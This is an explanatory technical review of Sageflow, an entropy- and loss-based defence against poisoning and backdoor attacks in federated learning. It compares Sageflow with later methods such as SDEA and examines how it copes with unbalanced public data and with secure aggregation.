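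Loss weighting therefore probably provided most of Sageflow's protection against the backdoor, and two comparisons support this. When no clients were slow, Zeno+, which tests only loss, kept the attack success rate almost as low as Sageflow did. When FedAsync was combined with Sageflow's filter and loss weighting, only the filter had any effect, and the attack success rate ended at 99.99% on MNIST, 99.86% on Fashion-MNIST and 91.34% on CIFAR-10. If the filter used the same threshold there as in Sageflow, it was letting the backdoored models through.

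Changing the settings between attacks is a weakness, because a server's operator does not know in advance which attack to expect. Park and colleagues did not show that one pair of settings handles all three attacks. Their tests with label flipping led them to recommend a $\delta$ between 1 and 2. A value of 5 could reduce ordinary accuracy, but their tables list only attack success rates for the backdoor runs.

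Sageflow did not stop the unscaled version of the attack, in which the attacker sends its corrupted model without enlarging it. The corrupted model's entropy and loss on the public data both look normal. The attack's success rate rose more slowly with Sageflow than with the other defences, over 300 rounds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 2,000 on CIFAR-10, but Park and colleagues concluded that none of the methods fully defended against it.

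### More attackers

Park and colleagues also raised the attack ratio from 0.2 to 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST, without slow clients. Under label flipping, Sageflow stayed accurate up to a ratio of 0.4, but its accuracy fell at 0.5 and above. Under model poisoning, it did well even at 0.6.

The formula for the weights helps to explain the difference. Suppose every client has the same amount of data, $\delta = 1$, and each malicious model has $R$ times the loss of an honest one. If a share $r$ of the models that pass the filter are malicious, their combined weight is

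$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)R}$$

With $R = 4$, an illustrative value for flipped labels, the attackers get 6% of the weight at an attacker ratio of 0.2, 14% at 0.4, 20% at 0.5 and 27% at 0.6. As the global model gets worse, the losses of honest clients rise because they start from that model, so $R$ falls and the attackers gain weight.

The model poisoning runs used −10$w$, an attack that loss weighting can counter without the filter. With $R = 1{,}000$ and 60% malicious clients, loss weighting leaves the attackers only 0.15% of the weight. The filter is needed against −0.1$w$, but Park and colleagues did not test that attack with more than 20% malicious clients, so the filter's expected resistance to a majority of attackers remains unconfirmed.

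Under the same attack, Multi-Krum did well when the operator set the expected number of attackers to four of the 20 clients, but much worse when the operator set it to three. With slow clients, it did badly even at the highest setting its guarantee allows, because the number of attackers could still exceed that setting.

### Outside tests on handwritten digits

Huang and colleagues compared their own method with Sageflow on MNIST. The public data came from a different source than the clients' data: USPS (scanned digits from post), SVHN (photographed house numbers) or SYN (synthetic digits). They used six attacks: two kinds of label flipping, random noise, A Little Is Enough, Min-Max, and Min-Sum, which limits the malicious update's total squared distance to the honest updates. They also varied the attack ratio (0.2 or 0.4) and how unevenly they divided the classes among clients. Together,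 these settings give 72 results for Sageflow.

Of these, 63 are above 98%. The other nine come from the attack that changes half the labels to random wrong classes. The lowest is 92.57%, with SYN as public data, an attack ratio of 0.2 and the milder of the two class splits. Accuracy in that setting was higher, at 96.11%, with twice the share of attackers, so some of the variation is probably chance. These figures are from the paper's table, but its text lists the lowest as 89.51%.

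Random flipping was the hardest attack for Sageflow, which is odd because the same researchers had measured entropies above 2 nats for such attackers on CIFAR-10, and a threshold of 1 would have caught those models. The threshold may have been higher in the MNIST tests, or the attackers' entropy may have been lower on digits. Loss weighting would then have offered little protection, since a model trained on half-random labels still favours the correct class and has a moderate loss.

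Other defenses often scored high on MNIST too, which makes Sageflow's accuracy there less impressive. DnC, which uses a matrix decomposition to find outlying updates and needs no public data, never fell below 98.43% in the same settings. RFA stayed above 97% at an attack ratio of 0.2, but at 0.4 it fell as low as 68.58% under the Min-Max attack, where Sageflow stayed near 99%.

An earlier benchmark by several of the same researchers, *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), gives a much less favourable picture. Both papers tested Sageflow on MNIST with SVHN as public data and used FedProx, a variant of local training that penalises clients for moving far from the global model. These are the results with 40% attackers and the more uneven class split:

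| Attack | Accuracy in the 2023 benchmark | Accuracy in Huang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Half the labels flipped to one wrong class | 98.73% | 98.90% |
| Half the labels flipped at random | 98.31% | 96.96% |
| Random noise | 89.85% | 99.01% |
| Min-Sum | 85.01% | 99.04% |

The results for label flipping are similar, but those for the two model poisoning attacks differ by 9 and 14 points. The benchmark also included clients trained on USPS digits, where accuracy without attackers was about 96.7%. Under Min-Sum with 40% attackers, Sageflow's accuracy fell to 50.59% with the more uneven split and 14.09% with the milder one. Accuracy stayed above 95% in both cases with a defence that trims the extreme values of each parameter.

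The cause of the disagreement is unclear, but it could be different thresholds, loss exponents or code. According to the benchmark paper, a completely fair comparison is hard because methods come with different code, and some implementations came from unofficial repositories. In any case, Sageflow's performance under model poisoning seems to depend heavily on details of the setup.

The Sageflow figures in the *ATR-Bench* (2025) benchmark match the 2023 results to the second decimal, so they appear to be reprinted. Neither outside test has Sageflow results for CIFAR-10, the dataset where Park and colleagues found its largest advantage.

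### Weaknesses in how researchers test defences

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences, including Sageflow's, and identified six common problems in the papers' experiments. Park and colleagues avoided several of these problems when they tested Sageflow by using strongly non-IID data, training with FedAvg instead of a slower algorithm, and including CIFAR-10 as well as easier datasets.

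Relying on easy datasets is one of the six problems, and it affects the outside tests more. Khan and colleagues tested the trimming defence against an attack tailored to it, with 20% of clients as attackers. Accuracy fell by at most about two points on MNIST but by up to 50 on CIFAR-10. A result near 99% on MNIST may therefore be a poor guide to performance on harder tasks. Some failures are still visible on MNIST, though, where the −0.1$w$ attack reduced FedAvg's accuracy to 22%.

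Another problem, Khan and colleagues found, is that almost all the papers, including Sageflow's, report only the global model's accuracy and not how well it works for each client. In one of their own runs under attack, the global accuracy was 66%, but the accuracy for most clients was lower. Leaving out per-client results matters for an entropy filter because the main risk to honest clients is that the filter will exclude them. In Park and colleagues' setup, each of the 100 clients had two classes, so about 20 clients held any given class. If the filter wrongly rejected one of them, the others would still teach the global model that class, and its accuracy would hardly change. The tests could not show what happens to a client that is the only one with a certain kind of data.

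The share of attackers also limits where the results apply. Four malicious clients out of 20 is conceivable in a federation of companies or hospitals. In a system of 300,000 phones, 20% would be 60,000 devices, which Khan and colleagues consider impractical for an attacker to control. They simulated such a system using a language task with data from the website Stack Overflow. A strong attack did not affect plain averaging when fewer than 5% of clients were malicious, so a defence may add little there, at least against that attack.

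Backdoor research has similar problems. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, notes that papers differ in the number of clients and attackers, the frequency of attacks and how much client data differ, and test each attack against only a few defences. Park and colleagues used a different data split, attack ratio and batch size in their backdoor tests than in their other tests, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

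The most serious gap in Sageflow's original evaluation is that the attackers did not try to evade the defence. −0.1$w$, label flipping and the scaled backdoor all follow fixed rules that do not depend on entropy or loss. Khan and colleagues showed how misleading such tests can be by studying FLDetector, a defence that predicts each client's next update and removes clients that deviate from the prediction. In one set of tests, FLDetector identified every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack that keeps malicious updates close to the predictions. Against it, with FedAvg and 20% attackers, FLDetector missed every attacker on both datasets and two-thirds of them on CIFAR-10.

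They did not try this with Sageflow, but *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has since reported that an attacker who anticipates the server's defences can defeat three common types, including Sageflow's entropy filter.

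## What data, threshold and access does the server need?

Sageflow's server needs a small dataset that resembles the clients' data, an entropy threshold suited to the task, and every client's model in readable form. In Park and colleagues' tests, 600 images were enough and thresholds from 1 to 2 nats worked, but those tests used only ten classes. Access to individual models is the hardest requirement to meet, because secure aggregation, a standard privacy protection, hides them from the server.

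### How many images?

Park and colleagues varied the size of the public data on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. They tested label flipping, model poisoning and a backdoor attack, and reported the results as curves.

| Share of the training set | Images | Images per class, if balanced | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 18 | 1.8 | Weakened |
| 1% | 600 | 60 | Robust |
| 2% | 1,200 | 120 | Robust |
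| 6% | 3,600 | 360 | Robust |

The smallest sufficient number lies somewhere between 18 and 600, a range they did not test.

With only 18 images, the average loss is probably less reliable than the average entropy. A model sent as −0.1$w$ makes nearly uniform predictions on almost any image, so a few images are enough to detect it by its entropy. Loss varies far more from image to image. For the honest two-class client that is always 99% sure, the loss is 0.01 on some images and 6.80 on others. The standard error of that client's average loss is 0.64 with 18 random images and 0.11 with 600. A sample of 18 also has a 15% chance of missing any given class, so it will typically lack one or two of the ten classes.

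The number of images per class is a better guide to how much data the server needs than a percentage of the training data. In the chest X-ray test, the server's 15 images made up 6% of the small training set. Park and colleagues chose five per class because they considered this the lowest reasonable number for estimating entropy and loss.

### Where do the images come from?

In Park and colleagues' main tests, the public data came from the same source as the clients' data. A real server rarely has such data, and images from another domain can make honest models' predictions look uncertain.

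For the size test, each client instead sent part of its own data to the server. This gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect, and a malicious client can send mislabelled images. False labels distort the loss but do not affect entropy. If many public images carry flipped labels, a model trained on the same flipped labels will look better than it should.

Park and colleagues raise both objections against a rival defence, DiverseFL. Its server keeps a sample of each client's data, computes the update the sample would produce, and compares it with the update the client sent. With 2% of each client's data on the server, DiverseFL reached 85.55% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, while Sageflow reached 86.54%. The server also has to record which images came from which client.

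Park and colleagues argue that data centres usually hold some public data, such as anonymised medical records. In *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates*, Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues (2026) argue that a server with representative data may not need federated learning at all. They make this objection to another defence, FLTrust, but it applies to Sageflow too. In the Fashion-MNIST tests, the server had 1,200 images from all ten classes, while each client had 588 images from two. Park and colleagues did not compare Sageflow with a model trained only on the server's images, so it is unclear how much the clients added. Some later methods avoid the problem by generating synthetic images.

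### Unbalanced data and the comparison with FLTrust

FLTrust also relies on a small dataset at the server, but uses it for training. In each round, the server trains its own model on the data and gives each client a weight based on cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the client's update points in the same direction as the server's. Park and colleagues compared the two methods under the −0.1$w$ attack with some slow clients, using the same public data and the same grouping of late models.| Dataset and public data | Sageflow | FLTrust |
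|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, balanced classes | 86.54% | 86.56% |
| Fashion-MNIST, unbalanced classes | 85.6% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10, balanced classes | 66.48% | 10% |

When the server's Fashion-MNIST data is balanced, Sageflow and FLTrust perform equally well. When it is unbalanced, Sageflow loses about one percentage point of accuracy and FLTrust about five. A likely reason is that FLTrust's server trains mostly on the common classes, so its update points away from those of honest clients whose data comes from rare classes. The entropy test only has to distinguish confident predictions from uncertain ones, which it can do with images from almost any class. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust failed even with balanced data, which Park and colleagues attribute to the harder dataset and the extreme differences between clients.

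In further tests without slow clients, Sageflow stayed ahead of FedAvg, RFA and Zeno+ under both label flipping and model poisoning, at both degrees of imbalance tested.

Loss weighting is more sensitive than the entropy filter to class imbalance in the server's public data. Suppose two equally skilled, honest clients are each 99% sure of one of their own two classes on every image, but the first client's classes make up 40% of the public data and the second's make up 5%. Their losses are 4.1 and 6.5, so with $\delta = 1$ the first client gets 1.6 times the weight of the second. With $\delta = 5$, the setting for backdoor attacks, it gets ten times the weight.

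Entropy needs no labels, so a hospital network could run the filter on scans that no doctor has labelled, which makes public data much easier to find. But without labels, the network could not use loss weighting, which protects against consistently flipped labels and the −10$w$ attack.

### The threshold sweep

Park and colleagues tested seven thresholds from 0.3 to 10 nats on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the clients sending −0.1$w$. Thresholds between 1 and 2 worked on both datasets. Accuracy was poor at 0.3 because the server discarded too many honest clients. It was also poor at 2.5 and 10, which are above the maximum entropy for ten classes, so the filter could never remove any clients.

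Park and colleagues conclude that the threshold is easy to tune. A wide range of thresholds worked in their setup because the gap between honest two-class clients and attackers was large. The gap was narrower among Huang and colleagues' nine clients. If their values are in nats, a threshold of 1.5 would have worked in both experiments.

### Why a threshold does not transfer between tasks

The maximum entropy, ln $Q$, rises with the number of classes $Q$, so the same threshold can be lenient in one task and strict in another.

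| Classes | Maximum entropy (nats) | 1 nat as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 144% |
| 3 | 1.099 | 91% |
| 10 | 2.303 | 43% |
| 62 | 4.127 | 24% |

With two classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", a threshold of 1 removes no clients, not even one whose model classifies every scan at random.

A threshold of 1 can be too strict for FEMNIST, whose 62 classes are handwritten digits and upper-case and lower-case letters. A model that splits its probability evenly among zero, capital O and small o has an entropy of 1.10 on images of those characters, which is above the threshold even though the model has correctly ruled out the other 59 classes. This did not cause visible trouble in Park and colleagues' FEMNIST run. They describe the setting as the same as in their other model poisoning tests, which suggests that they kept the threshold of 1. If so, most honest models must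 have been confident enough to pass.

An operator can put all tasks on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing the entropy by its maximum:

$$E_{\text{norm}}(k) = \frac{E(k)}{\ln Q}$$

A threshold below 1 on this scale rejects any model that gives every class the same probability, whatever the number of classes. Sageflow's threshold of 1 nat for ten classes becomes 0.434, which corresponds to 0.30 nats for two classes and 1.79 nats for 62.

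Dividing by the maximum entropy does not make the threshold equally strict for every number of classes, however. If a model gives its top class the same probability on every image and splits the rest equally among the others, then to pass at 0.434 that top probability must be at least 91% with two classes, 87% with three, 78% with ten and 71% with 62. An honest client with a hard two-class task may have a model that typically gives its top class a probability of 70%. The model's entropy is then 0.61 nats, or 88% of the maximum, so the filter rejects it.

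Dividing entropy by the logarithm of the number of classes in the task also ignores how many classes each client holds. A model that chooses only between two classes has a normalised entropy of at most 0.30 in a ten-class task and 0.17 in a 62-class task, but up to 1 in a two-class task. The division also does not account for blurry images, unfamiliar public data or a training method that lowers confidence. Two ten-class tasks can therefore still need different thresholds after their entropies are divided by ln 10.

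### Tuning without knowing who is honest

A fixed threshold does not require an honest majority, but someone has to choose it. If 15 of 20 clients send −0.1$w$, the server can discard all 15. Park and colleagues had assigned the malicious clients themselves, so they could see that the threshold separated them from the honest ones. An operator sees only a list of entropies. If eight clients score between 0.8 and 1.5 and two score above 2, the two could be attackers or clinics with poor scanners. Some later methods set a percentile instead of a fixed value, but the operator then has to guess how many clients to reject.

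The operator could try several thresholds and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on the public data. This requires labels for that data and a separate training run for each threshold. Attackers who behave well during these runs would also make a lenient threshold look safe.

The server could also simulate clients, as Bendoukha and colleagues do to train a different kind of filter. Their server divides its own dataset into many uneven samples and trains on them both honestly and maliciously, so it knows which of the resulting examples are malicious. In their experiments, this took 25 training runs of 50 epochs, with one honest and one malicious update per epoch. An operator could measure prediction entropy on such simulated models and place the threshold between the two groups. How well that threshold worked would depend on whether the simulated clients were as varied and as uncertain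 as the real ones.

### Running cost

For $K$ client models with $|w|$ parameters each, Park and colleagues give the running time per round as

$$O(n_{\text{pub}}\,|w|\,K)$$

This is the same as for the loss test Zeno, and higher than for RFA by a factor of $n_{\text{pub}}$.

In the CIFAR-10 runs without slow clients, the server ran 20 models on 1,000 public images each round, making 20,000 predictions. Each client trained on 490 images five times. Training on an image takes roughly as much computation as three predictions, because the network also has to compute gradients, so each client did the equivalent of about 7,350 predictions. The server's extra work was therefore about the same as three clients' training.

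That is easy for a data centre. With 5,000 phones per round, the same 1,000 public images would require five million predictions. Each model's test is independent, so the server can spread the predictions over many machines. Using 600 images would cut the work by 40%.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

A client's model can reveal information about the data it trained on. In secure aggregation, clients add masks that cancel in the sum, so the server can't read individual models. Suppose one client's parameter is 3 and another's is 5, and the two agree on a secret random number, 40. The first adds it and sends 43, and the second subtracts it and sends −35. The server learns that the total is 8, which is all it needs for the average, but it can't work out either client's parameter from the number that client sent.

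The server needs access to each client's model to apply an entropy filter. Park and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion and leave combining the filter with secure aggregation to future work.

The server could still measure the entropy of the new global model. A sudden rise, which the −0.1$w$ attack can cause, would alert the operator but not identify the attackers. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) make this kind of monitoring possible when the whole training process is encrypted, in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*. Their system occasionally releases a copy of the global model, with noise added for privacy, to show whether training is going well. Training continues on the version without noise. On FEMNIST, the final test loss was 1.09, compared with 2.37 when clients added noise to every update.

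*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to what an entropy filter needs. It lets each client prove that its hidden update passes a test. The client splits the update and a proof into shares and distributes them among the other clients, which check the proof together without learning the update. The server then receives only the sum of the updates that passed. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, a round on MNIST took 2.4 seconds.

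The test can be any calculation built from additions and multiplications, as long as its settings are public. Sageflow's entropy threshold fits this general form, because it judges each model separately and uses public data. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues name Zeno++, a related loss test, as suitable. But the 2.4 seconds do not apply to an entropy test, because a client would have to prove that it had run its network correctly on hundreds of images, including every ReLU, exponential and logarithm, none of which is an addition or multiplication. Loss weighting fits even less well, because the proof only shows whether a model passes or fails, while Sageflow's weights depend on the size of every client's loss.

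### Filtering encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate with numbers it cannot read. Bendoukha and colleagues use it to filter client updates in four steps:

1. The server subtracts the client's encrypted model from the encrypted global model in one selected layer.
2. It condenses the difference to 8 or 64 numbers.
3. A support vector machine, a simple classifier trained on the simulated updates, turns these numbers into an encrypted weight between 0 and 1.
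4. The server multiplies the client's model by that weight, adds up the results and rescales them, without ever learning who received a low weight.

The researchers trained a separate filter for each of four attacks. The F1 score, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of cases detected, ranged from 89.2% for shuffled labels to 94.1% for reversed gradients. Filtering took 6 to 24 seconds and the whole aggregation 8 to 26 seconds, excluding a 23-to-33-second step that the server can run while clients train. With ten clients, five of them malicious, the filter kept the backdoor's success rate below 25%, compared with nearly 100% without a defence. Under label shuffling, accuracy was still about ten percentage points lower than in a run without attackers.

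This filter never runs a client's model on an image, so it produces no prediction entropy, but the server still needs data. In the CIFAR-10 simulations, it used 10,000 images from that dataset, ten times as many as Sageflow's server had.

Other recent systems also examine parameters instead of predictions. The server in *SRFed* (2026) measures how closely each layer of an encrypted client model aligns with the global model, then groups the clients by those measurements. *PRoVeFL* (2026) adapts existing defences to encrypted updates. One of these is norm clipping, which shortens any update above a set length. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compresses the updates first so that the private calculations run faster.

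Computing an entropy under encryption is possible in principle but takes a lot of computation. The encryption scheme that Bendoukha and colleagues use supports only addition and multiplication, so other functions must be approximated by polynomials. They used a polynomial of degree 32 for a single S-shaped function, applied once per client. An entropy filter would need an approximation for every ReLU unit on every public image, plus more for the softmax and the logarithm. These approximations are accurate only within a chosen range, such as −15 to 15. An attacker who sends −10$w$ can push the scores into the thousands, where the polynomial no longer approximates the function and the computed entropy is meaningless.

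In *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022) test encrypted models on data without the approximations, to measure each client's contribution. The server computes the additions and multiplications of one layer under encryption and sends the result to a client. The client decrypts it, applies the activation function and returns the output in protected form for the next layer. The client that handles the last layer sees the scores and could compute their entropy, although the published protocol uses only the predicted classes.

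On an MNIST network, the version with one server took 277 times as long as the unencrypted calculation, or 76 hours instead of 17 minutes. A version with two servers took 40 times as long. These totals cover many combinations of clients, so a filter that tests each model once would take less time, but the slowdown per model could be similar. A bigger obstacle is that Zheng and colleagues assume every participant follows the protocol. A malicious client that handled the last layer could report a low entropy for an accomplice's model.

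A federation with encrypted updates may not need entropy to defend against −0.1$w$, the attack that entropy detects best. If the client's trained model is close to the global model $w_t$, the update it sends is about −0.1$w_t$ − $w_t$ = −1.1$w_t$, which has a larger norm than the global model itself. Honest updates are usually much smaller once training is under way, so norm clipping should greatly reduce the attack's effect without running the model on any images.

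## How have later methods changed the use of entropy?

Later methods replace Sageflow's fixed threshold with rules that depend on all the clients together. In Self-Driven Entropy Aggregation (SDEA), Huang and colleagues give every client a weight and adjust the weights until the combined model makes confident and varied predictions. In *SD-CSFL*, Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues (2026) rank clients by entropy and discard those at both ends. SDEA runs on unrelated, unlabelled images and SD-CSFL on generated ones, so neither needs real data from the clients' task. When 40% of clients were attackers on CIFAR-10, SDEA kept accuracy between 57% and 65%, while RFA fell as low as 10%. SD-CSFL's published detection rates do not fit the rule its paper describes.

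### Weights instead of a threshold

Sageflow's server tests each client's model separately. SDEA's server tests only a mixture of them. Every client $k$ has an adjustable number $M_k$, which softmax turns into a weight $m_k$, and the server mixes the client models $w^k$ accordingly:

$$m_k = \frac{e^{M_k}}{\sum_j e^{M_j}}, \qquad \bar w = \sum_k m_k\, w^k$$

In each round, after the clients have sent their models, the server does the following:

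1. It runs the mixture $\bar w$ on a batch of 64 public images.
2. It computes a loss from the predictions, using no labels, and changes the numbers $M_k$ slightly to reduce that loss.
3. It repeats this for 20 passes over the public images.
4. It sorts the clients into two groups by weight, treats the group with the larger weights as honest, and divides that group's total weight equally among its members.

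The client models themselves stay fixed, so with ten clients the server is learning only ten numbers. By the chain rule, the loss $\mathcal L$ changes with $M_k$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial M_k} = m_k \,\bigl\langle \nabla \mathcal L(\bar w),\; w^k - \bar w \bigr\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product of two vectors. A client therefore gains weight if moving the mixture towards its model would lower the loss. The change in weight depends on the model's effect on the mixture, and only indirectly on the client's own entropy.

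The methods also differ in how much computation the server does. Each of SDEA's 20 passes requires a prediction and a gradient for every image, which together take roughly as much computation as three predictions. The total is equivalent to about 60 predictions per image. Sageflow makes one prediction per image for each client, so on the same images SDEA requires about six times as much computation with ten clients and about the same amount with 60. This estimate excludes the computation needed to rebuild the mixture for every batch.

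### Why low entropy alone picks too few clients

The simplest loss would be the mixture's average entropy. Attackers' models are uncertain in the cases that Huang and colleagues measured, so minimising entropy lowers their weights, but it also lowers the weights of most honest clients.

In the nine-client measurements, client 2 had an entropy of 0.85 nats and client 3 had 0.90. Under the simplifying assumption that the mixture's entropy is the weighted average of the clients' entropies, the lowest possible value is 0.85, and the server can reach it only by giving client 2 all the weight. Client 3 would then get none, although its model is nearly as confident. In a real network, minimizing entropy may favour a single client even more strongly, because averaging models trained on different classes tends to make the predictions less confident.

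The effect then reinforces itself. The next global model is mostly the favoured client's model, so that client starts the next round from parameters that already suit its data. Huang and colleagues compare this to the rich getting richer.

They tested each part of SDEA on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of them malicious, and public images from Tiny-ImageNet. These are the accuracies under three of the six attacks:

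| Parts used | Half the labels flipped to one wrong class | Random noise | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 39.45% | 33.86% | 33.27% |
| Diversity | 65.90% | 12.65% | 10.00% |
| Entropy and diversity | 51.83% | 53.86% | 52.31% |
| Entropy and equal shares | 58.75% | 55.60% | 47.80% |
| Diversity and equal shares | 66.96% | 33.51% | 22.52% |
| All three | 67.68% | 69.21% | 67.47% |

With entropy alone, accuracy was between 33% and 40% under all six attacks. Such different attacks would be unlikely to do the same damage, so the attackers were probably not the main problem. A global model built from one or two honest clients would perform about equally badly whichever attack the server had blocked.

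### Confident and varied

The diversity term rewards the mixture for predicting many different classes across a batch. For a batch $B$ with predictions $P_i$, the full loss is

$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} H(P_i) \;-\; H(\bar P), \qquad \bar P = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} P_i$$

The first part is the average entropy of the predictions, which should be low. The second is the entropy of the average prediction, which should be high. (The published formula also divides both entropies by the number of classes, which does not change which weights are best.)

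The difference between these entropies is a standard quantity, mutual information. Pick an image $X$ at random from the batch and draw a class $Y$ from the model's predicted probabilities for it. The distribution of $Y$ over the whole batch is $\bar P$, and its distribution once $X$ is known is $P_i$. So

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} H(P_i) = -\mathcal L$$

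Minimising SDEA's loss therefore maximises the mutual information between input and prediction, which measures how much a prediction depends on the image. For four models with ten classes, the values in nats are:

| Model | Average entropy | Entropy of the average prediction | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every class, for every image | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 0.99 on "shirt", for every image | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
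| 0.99 on one of two classes, each for half the images | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 on one of ten classes, each for a tenth of the images | 0.08 | 2.30 | 2.22 |

A model that classifies every image as a shirt easily passes Sageflow's entropy threshold, but its mutual information is zero, the same as for a model that gives every class equal probability. The last two rows show why the diversity term helps honest clients. A mixture that draws on clients with different classes can get as high as 2.30, while one dominated by a single client with two classes cannot get much beyond 0.69.

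Either term alone can be optimised by a useless model, since a constant confident prediction minimises entropy and a uniform prediction maximises diversity. With diversity alone, the server can improve its score by giving weight to a noise attacker, whose predictions are close to uniform, and accuracy in the ablation fell to 12.65%. Under label flipping, accuracy with diversity alone was still 65.90%, probably because a model trained on half-correct labels does little harm even with a large weight.

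Renaming the classes does not change mutual information. If a group of attackers shifted every label by one, a mixture of only their models could therefore score as highly as a mixture of honest ones. Huang and colleagues flipped only half of each attacker's labels, so their tests do not cover this case.

### Equal shares for the clients judged honest

Even with both terms, accuracy was only 50% to 54%. The last step, which evens out the honest clients' weights, added about 15 or 16 points under every attack.

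Suppose the learned weights of five clients are 0.40, 0.32, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.04. The server puts the first three in a high group and the last two in a low group. The high group's weights total 0.90, so each of its members gets 0.30. The low group keeps its learned weights. SDEA reduces the influence of suspected attackers without excluding them, so an honest client placed in the low group can still contribute a little.

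This step discards most of what the server has learned about individual weights. The server uses entropy and diversity to decide which clients belong to the honest group, then gives every member equal weight. The large gain in accuracy suggests that the learned weights separate attackers from honest clients well but rank the honest ones poorly.

Accuracy depends on how the server groups the clients. Huang and colleagues use FINCH, a clustering method that links each client to the one with the most similar weight and needs no preset number of groups. K-means, which does need one, gave accuracies 2 to 7 points lower. DBSCAN, which looks for dense clusters, did slightly better than FINCH under label flipping, but its accuracy fell to 33.93% under Min-Max.

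The server looks for a low group in every round, even when nobody is attacking. Huang and colleagues report no accuracies for runs without attackers, so the harm to honest clients in that case is unknown. It should be smaller than the harm from a wrong rejection in Sageflow, since the low group keeps some weight.

### SDEA against RFA and DnC

The strongest competitors on CIFAR-10 were RFA, based on the geometric median, and DnC, based on outlier detection. These are the accuracies with ten clients and the milder of two uneven class splits:

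| Attack | SDEA, 20% attackers | RFA, 20% | DnC, 20% | SDEA, 40% attackers | RFA, 40% | DnC, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the labels flipped to one wrong class | 67.68% | 67.12% | 65.55% | 65.08% | 64.93% | 64.80% |
| Half the labels flipped at random | 65.82% | 64.17% | 64.72% | 65.29% | 62.82% | 64.25% |
| Random noise | 69.21% | 58.19% | 64.72% | 62.27% | 24.40% | 56.37% |
| A Little Is Enough | 68.32% | 64.48% | 64.21% | 61.23% | 24.26% | 58.37% |
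| Min-Max | 67.47% | 62.72% | 64.29% | 62.20% | 12.21% | 58.50% |
| Min-Sum | 67.80% | 63.29% | 64.25% | 63.22% | 13.49% | 58.15% |

Under label flipping, SDEA, DnC and RFA perform about the same. Under the other four attacks, SDEA leads DnC by about 3 to 6 points, whether there are two attackers or four. Its lead over RFA is 4 to 11 points with two attackers and 37 to 50 points with four.

The advantage over DnC is less consistent when classes are split more unevenly among clients. In that setting, with 40% attackers, DnC led 59.75% to 56.63% under the Min-Max attack and led slightly when attackers flipped labels to one wrong class. RFA did best of the three under label flipping, with 64.86%.

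Small gaps in these tables mean little, because the paper reports SDEA's accuracy under Min-Max as 69.29% in one table and 67.47% in the others, for settings that appear identical.

On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracies of SDEA and RFA were within about a point of each other with 20% attackers. With 40% attackers, SDEA stayed near 87% or 88% under the four attacks on parameters, while RFA dropped to between 62% and 81%. On MNIST, SDEA reached 99.10% in the setting where Sageflow had its lowest accuracy, 92.57%.

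### Which images and settings work

The public images can be very different from the clients' own. When clients held CIFAR-10 images, which show animals and vehicles, SDEA worked about as well with Market1501's photographs of pedestrians as with Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points with photographed house numbers and by 2 to 6 with synthetic digits. Huang and colleagues attribute the better results with Market1501 and Tiny-ImageNet to the greater variety of their images. They also state that pure noise images would not work, because the predictions would carry no useful information.

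This removes one of Sageflow's main practical difficulties, since unlabelled photographs are easy to find. It does not remove the need for tuning. Huang and colleagues present learned weights as free of the sensitive settings that a threshold requires, but their own tests show a strong dependence on batch size:

| Images per batch | Labels flipped to one wrong class | Random noise | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
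| 16 | 67.37% | 68.81% | 67.52% |
| 64 | 67.68% | 69.21% | 67.47% |
| 512 | 68.91% | 63.70% | 61.12% |
| 1,024 | 69.29% | 62.11% | 49.87% |

Larger batches help a little against label flipping but hurt a lot against Min-Max. Because the attack isn't known in advance, the server can't match the batch size to it. One possible reason for the decline against Min-Max is that larger batches mean fewer weight adjustments per pass. If the number of passes and the size of each adjustment stay the same, batches of 1,024 give a sixteenth as many adjustments as batches of 64, so the weights may not move far enough to separate the attackers.

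### Learning weights from losses

A server can also learn the weights without entropy. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, choose them together with the global model's parameters $\theta$ so as to minimise the clients' weighted training loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\, m}\; \sum_k m_k\, f_k(\theta) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_k m_k = 1, \quad 0 \le m_k \le t$$

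Here $f_k$ is client $k$'s loss on its own data, and at most $s$ clients may have a weight above zero. Without the cap $t$, this method would have the same problem as entropy alone, because for any fixed $\theta$ the total is lowest when the client with the smallest loss gets all the weight. The cap forces the server to spread the weight, much as SDEA's equal shares do.

If the operator expects four attackers among ten clients and sets $s = 6$ and $t = 1/6$, the only permitted weights are one sixth each for six clients. A higher cap allows unequal weights. Parsa and colleagues argue that this is useful with non-IID data, because once the attackers are gone, some classes may be rare among the remaining clients and need more weight.

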